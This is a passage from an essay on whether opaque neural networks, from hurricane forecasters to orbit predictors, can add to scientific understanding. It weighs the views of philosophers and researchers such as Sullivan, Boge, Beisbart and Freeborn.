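Checking whether the forecasts obeyed the laws of physics would not have shown which networks were going to miss the hurricane. Near the centre of a real cyclone, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the forces that throw the spinning air outwards. Sun and colleagues found that the faulty networks' forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, but the networks trained on all the storms did about as badly, so the check would have raised doubts about both.

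The networks could transfer some of what they learned between regions. Those trained on strong cyclones in other regions predicted that the unfamiliar ones would strengthen, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. Training on strong storms outside the tropics didn't help. Those storms can have equally low pressures, but they get their energy in a different way, which is probably why.

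Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to share this weakness, but newer evidence is more encouraging. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that models that predict a range of outcomes forecast record-breaking heat better than Europe's leading physics-based system in every region they considered. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes. Wessel and colleagues think that many reported failures came from judging models on a single forecast. If a storm is equally likely to reach winds of 30 or 60 metres per second, a network trained to minimize its squared error will predict 45, and so miss the extreme even if it has learned the odds correctly.

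That can't explain the missed hurricanes, since the networks trained on strong storms also made single forecasts and did much better. A better explanation for the conflicting results is that record weather in one place may be ordinary elsewhere in the training data. Predicting a town's hottest day ever is then more like the test with one region removed than the test with every strong cyclone removed. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a test closer to the one without strong cyclones. Its network produced rainstorms beyond the range of its training data, approaching the most extreme storms that the researchers had withheld, though generating a plausible storm is easier than forecasting a particular one.

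A test of the newest cyclone models doesn't show how they would forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data either. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with the European system. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, a model called FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm actually went than the European system did. But FGN still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. Nobody had removed strong cyclones from its training data, so the comparison shows only that it is good at cyclones in general.

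### When people need to know what is inside

Scientists have the most reason to look inside a network when they have no other way to check its output. They can accept a proof that a computer has checked, or a protein that binds in the laboratory, without explaining the network that produced it. But no telescope can yet confirm PRIMO's extra detail, so scientists can justify believing it only by knowing how the method produced it and whether the method's assumptions hold.

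Changed conditions have a similar effect because they make an existing record less relevant. Examples include a hospital with different X-ray machines, a warmer climate, and a protein that evolution never produced. The network that predicted orbits without learning about forces was very accurate until researchers gave it a new task. People who know what a network relies on can ask whether that will still hold. Checking the training data can sometimes serve the same purpose with less work. Even without examining a network's weights, a forecaster who knew that its training data included no tropical storm below 988 hPa would have had good reason to doubt its forecast for Hurricane Lee.

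People need more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. A failed protein design wastes one test, but failing to forecast a hurricane can lead to many deaths. Very harmful events are also often rare, which makes it hard to build a convincing record. Even if a network had forecast all 20 Category 5 cyclones correctly, and each counted as an independent test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. A short record matters much less when predictions can be checked easily and reliably, but a hurricane forecast can't be checked until it is too late to evacuate.

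Scientists may be unable to find out what is inside a network even when they need to know. Probes for truth often fail on new kinds of data, and most features of large models have at best a rough label. An explanation tested only under familiar conditions may fail under new ones, just as the network does. Until better explanations are available, forecasters can run physics-based models alongside the networks and treat a large disagreement as a warning, and astronomers can publish the blurred image next to the sharp one.

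## Can a network that nobody understands add to scientific understanding?

Someone can have good reason to believe that something will happen without understanding why. Suppose a network predicts orbits perfectly, even for planets in newly discovered solar systems. After checking thousands of its predictions, an astronomer would have excellent reason to believe its forecast of where Mars will be next March. But if a student asked why Mars will be there, the astronomer couldn't answer from the forecast, which is only a list of positions.

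Being able to calculate something isn't enough to explain it. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow, and anyone who knows the angle can work out either length from the other. The height of the pole explains the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. As Posner and colleagues recount, critics used this example against the theory that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and starting conditions.

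### Evidence that links a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main limit on understanding is *link uncertainty*, not opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to model.

Her first example is a simple model of segregation that Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two kinds of coin, standing for two groups of people, sit on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though no coin moves just because it is in the minority. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, but not that any real city became segregated this way. Showing that required evidence about how people choose where to live, which closer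 study of the program couldn't provide. Researchers found some, though not much, about 20 years later.

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | Evidence linking it to the world | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes skin cancer in photographs of moles | Strong, because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer | Why a particular mole needs a biopsy |
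| Deep Patient, which predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records | Mixed | That records contain enough information to predict these problems, but not why a patient develops one |
| Guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Weak | That such guesses are possible, but not where sexual orientation comes from |

Deep Patient learned from the records of about 700,000 people and predicted disease more accurately than competing models. But it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence that a patient is ill. The network may therefore have relied on doctors' decisions as well as patients' health.

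Given five photographs of each man, the third network could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time. Its developers thought this supported the theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and facial features. But they noted that the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which are not part of the theory.

Sullivan makes an exception for a total black box, where people know only the inputs and outputs. She thinks networks are less opaque than this, because researchers know how they trained the networks and can find out roughly which parts of an image matter.

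This exception matters because reducing link uncertainty can require reducing opacity first. Everyone could see which assumption in Schelling's model needed testing, because he had written it down. But nobody can test whether the patterns in Deep Patient cause disease until someone finds out what they are. In the third case, people found the weak link partly because they had learned what the network was using.

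### Features that people have no concept for

Florian Boge makes a related objection in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*. He says that blaming link uncertainty "does not go far enough", because people also don't know what information a network has extracted from its data (what-opacity). *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart, 2025) summarizes an earlier paper in which Boge argued that a network's parameters have no content about the thing it predicts, so they don't explain it. The network might improve understanding if people understood its inputs and outputs, knew what it represented, and could connect this to an underlying mechanism.

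A network may be unable to add to scientific understanding if it relies on something unfamiliar to people. Clever Hans was a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. Researchers say a network has a Clever Hans problem when it relies on an accidental cue, such as a hospital's markings on an X-ray. Boge (2024) describes the opposite case in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. An "Actually Smart Hans" succeeds through features that do generalize, but people have no concept for them and may not even be able to pick them out.

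Boge doesn't think such a network has concepts of its own. He expects concepts to be stable and to combine freely. A dog seems to combine concepts in this way when it treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat. Networks have what he calls functional concept proxies, parts that function like concepts in some ways but fail where real concepts wouldn't. A network without real concepts probably couldn't tell people what it had found, either.

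*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes interpretation as translating what a model has learned into language that people can understand. An Actually Smart Hans would have learned something people have no word for yet, so they would have to form the concept before they could translate it.

It is hard to say whether any existing network is like this. AlphaFold 2 is an obvious candidate, because in a 2020 competition it predicted the shapes of about two-thirds of the test proteins as accurately as experiments could measure them, while people still couldn't say how a protein's sequence determines its shape. But it might be using familiar features in an unfamiliar form. Nobody can rule this out until someone identifies the features, and once someone has identified and described them, people have a concept for them. The Alzheimer's classifier also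 looked mysterious until researchers found that it relied on the length of DNA fragments.

### What it takes to understand why

Beisbart thinks that the answer depends on what people mean by understanding and on how they use the network. He starts with a scientist who has trained a network, knows what its inputs and outputs mean, and runs it to get a prediction. To understand why the predicted event happens, the scientist would have to meet five conditions:

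1. **Explanation.** There is an argument that leads to the event, contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information.
2. **Correctness.** The explanation is true, or at least fits the main data.
3. **Acceptance.** The scientist believes the explanation or accepts it in some weaker way.
4. **Ability.** The scientist can reason with it, for example to work out what would happen if conditions were slightly different.
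5. **Justification.** The scientist has good reasons for accepting it.

The scientist usually fails to meet the first condition. She can use the orbit network to make an argument of a kind: Mars is here now, planets move according to the function that the network computes, so Mars will be there next March. But the middle step only restates what the network does. The function might be built from a law of gravity or from a collection of useful correlations, and someone who has only run the network can't tell which.

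Scientists do know that a traditional weather simulation contains the relevant laws, because its programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it.

Beisbart considers some weaker ways of meeting the conditions. A person can trust that Berta knows where the party is without knowing where it is, and a scientist might have good reason to think that a network contains the right explanation without knowing what it is. Someone who used the network for years might also learn to anticipate its predictions. Beisbart would count that as some *objectual* understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected. But it isn't an understanding of why things happen, because it doesn't rest on an explanation.

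This is also where he disagrees with Sullivan. Even if there were very strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations, leaving little link uncertainty, people still wouldn't know whether it contains an explanation.

People can learn more from a model by running it many times with different inputs and comparing the results. Beisbart discusses a study in which Knüsel and Baumberger used a machine learning model (not a neural network) to reproduce global temperatures. The model reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included human influence on the climate, which suggests that human influence is at least part of the cause. But this reasoning fails if the input that researchers change is correlated with another cause that is missing from the data. To rule that out, researchers already have to know a good deal about the explanation.

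Prior knowledge was even more important in a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues. They trained a network on the observed orbits of our solar system, then used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravity from it. The network's design already assumed a force between each pair of bodies and included Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The phrase is a little unfair, since the design didn't specify how the force depends on distance. But the study doesn't show that a network without those assumptions would arrive at the same law, and Vafa and colleagues' orbit network apparently didn't.

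### Can the network itself understand?

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) asks whether the network itself, rather than its users, understands anything. His deliberately minimal definition doesn't require consciousness or language. A system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of that thing, the model tracks the property rather than merely memorizing it, fixed rules connect the model to the world, and the system can use the model to derive the property.

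One sign that a system hasn't just memorized its data is that its model compresses them:

length of the model + length of the data given the model < length of the data alone

The rule for adding modulo 113 fits on one line and gives all 12,769 sums, which a table would have to list one by one. Understanding, in the sense of compression, comes in degrees. Kepler understood orbits better than Tycho Brahe, who had measured the planets' positions, and Newton understood them better than Kepler.

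Freeborn fitted two models to a small set of historical observations of Mars. The first produced curves of the planet's longitude and latitude over time. Freeborn says that it captured the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards. It is hard to see how the data could show these loops, because each lasts only two or three months and the 12 observations in the main table are about 26 months apart.

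The second model was built to describe Mars's path as an ellipse around the sun, so training only had to find the numbers. It gave an eccentricity (a measure of how far an orbit is from a circle) of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687 days. Freeborn built Kepler's assumptions into the model and acknowledges that much of this understanding came from them.

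He expects most networks to have what he calls a *fractured* understanding, in which their internal variables don't match the ones scientists would naturally use, and they cover the data with a patchwork of local patterns instead of a few general principles. Training finds a patchwork easily, and once the error is low, further training does little to replace it with a single rule. The modular addition network did learn a general rule, but its task had a simple one, and its training penalized large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

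A patchwork is also harder to support with evidence. A correct prediction about Mars gives us some reason to trust Newton's law about Jupiter, but little reason to trust a network that handles the two planets with separate patterns.

This definition helps explain how a network can be excellent at one task and hopeless at a similar one. But it makes understanding fairly easy to achieve, and unless people can extract what a network understands in this sense, it doesn't help someone who wants to know why planets orbit the sun.

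### Solutions that physicists can't follow

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who applies AI to physics, thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand, according to Newsroom America's summary of the Huckins excerpt. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

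But he thinks new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable chunks. This should work well when a solution is hard to follow mainly because it is long. It would help much less if the chunks made no sense on their own, or if they involved features like those of an Actually Smart Hans.

### Models built from reusable mechanisms

Instead of interpreting finished models, Posner and colleagues would build what they call *mechanistic world models*, which would have three kinds of parts:

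- **Variables** describe the current state of a system. Each has a role, such as position or mass, which the model has to discover for itself.
- **Mechanisms** are rules that take variables in certain roles and calculate others.
- **Structure** specifies which variables fill which roles in a particular system.

Gravity, for example, could be a mechanism that takes two masses and the distance between them and returns a force. One structure would apply it to the sun and Mars, and another to the Earth and a cannonball. Training would reward accurate predictions, simple mechanisms and the reuse of existing mechanisms in new systems. The model would then suggest experiments to decide between competing explanations.

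Equation discovery, which includes symbolic regression, already does part of this by searching for short formulas that fit the data. One method, SINDy, starts from a list of possible terms and keeps as few as it can. Suppose a planet's acceleration towards the sun is 1 at distance 1 and 0.25 at distance 2, in suitable units. Both of these formulas fit:

acceleration = 1/r²
acceleration = (1/3)·(1/r) + (2/3)·(1/r³)

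The first formula is simpler, so the method ranks it higher. A measurement at distance 3 would decide between the two formulas, which predict 0.111 and 0.136 there.

Posner and colleagues see two main limits to equation discovery. It needs the right variables to begin with, and it looks for a single law for one phenomenon instead of parts that can be recombined. They also point out that its successes are mostly rediscoveries of known laws.

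The second limit seems less serious than the first. Posner and colleagues regard a scientific law as a mechanism with a very broad scope, so an equation like Newton's could become one of the reusable parts. Finding the right variables is a much harder problem, and their models would face it too. They cite a proof that no method can separate the underlying variables from observations without further assumptions, because infinitely many representations fit equally well.

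A preference for simplicity and reuse would supply such assumptions, but simplicity alone can be a weak guide, as planetary orbits show. To predict a planet moving in a plane around a known sun, Newton's law needs four starting numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Kepler's laws also need four, for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation and the planet's place on it. Looking only for a compact description of these orbits therefore gives little reason to choose Newton's law over Kepler's. That choice would require data on other things that gravity explains, such as the flight of cannonballs or the pull of one planet on another. Mechanistic world models are meant to learn across systems in this way, which is an advantage over fitting one equation to one dataset. But so far they are only a proposal, and Posner and colleagues leave open whether larger predictive models might develop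 similar parts without being designed to.

### Verdicts on the perfect orbit network

These positions lead to different verdicts on the network that predicts orbits perfectly. Some are extrapolations, since not everyone discussed here has written about such a case.

| Position | Does the network add to understanding? |
|---|---|
| Sullivan | Yes, if independent evidence connects what it relies on to what moves the planets |
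| Boge | Not until people know what it has learned and can connect that to a mechanism |
| Beisbart | Not if people only run it, though comparing many runs may help them find an explanation |
| Freeborn | The network itself understands something about orbits, and how much depends on how general its rules are |
| Krenn | Not enough, unless physicists can follow the solution from first principles |
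| Posner and colleagues | Not by predicting alone, so it would be better to build a model around reusable mechanisms |

Sullivan and Beisbart disagree most clearly about opaque networks in well-established areas of science. Astronomers already have overwhelming evidence about what moves the planets, so Sullivan could treat the orbit network like the one that recognizes skin cancer. Beisbart would reply that the astronomers' explanation comes from Newton, not the network. His view is more convincing here, because an astronomer who knows Newton's law can already say that a sun twice as heavy would pull twice as hard, and the network's list of positions adds nothing to that answer.

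The others would disagree more if researchers looked inside the network and found that it calculates ellipses. Freeborn would say that it understands orbits about as well as Kepler did. Boge would know what it had learned but would still lack a mechanism, and Posner and colleagues would object that an ellipse around the sun is no use for cannonballs. Beisbart's conditions don't settle the matter. Kepler's ellipses are a law that describes planetary motion without giving its cause, and Beisbart deliberately leaves open whether such a law is enough for an explanation.
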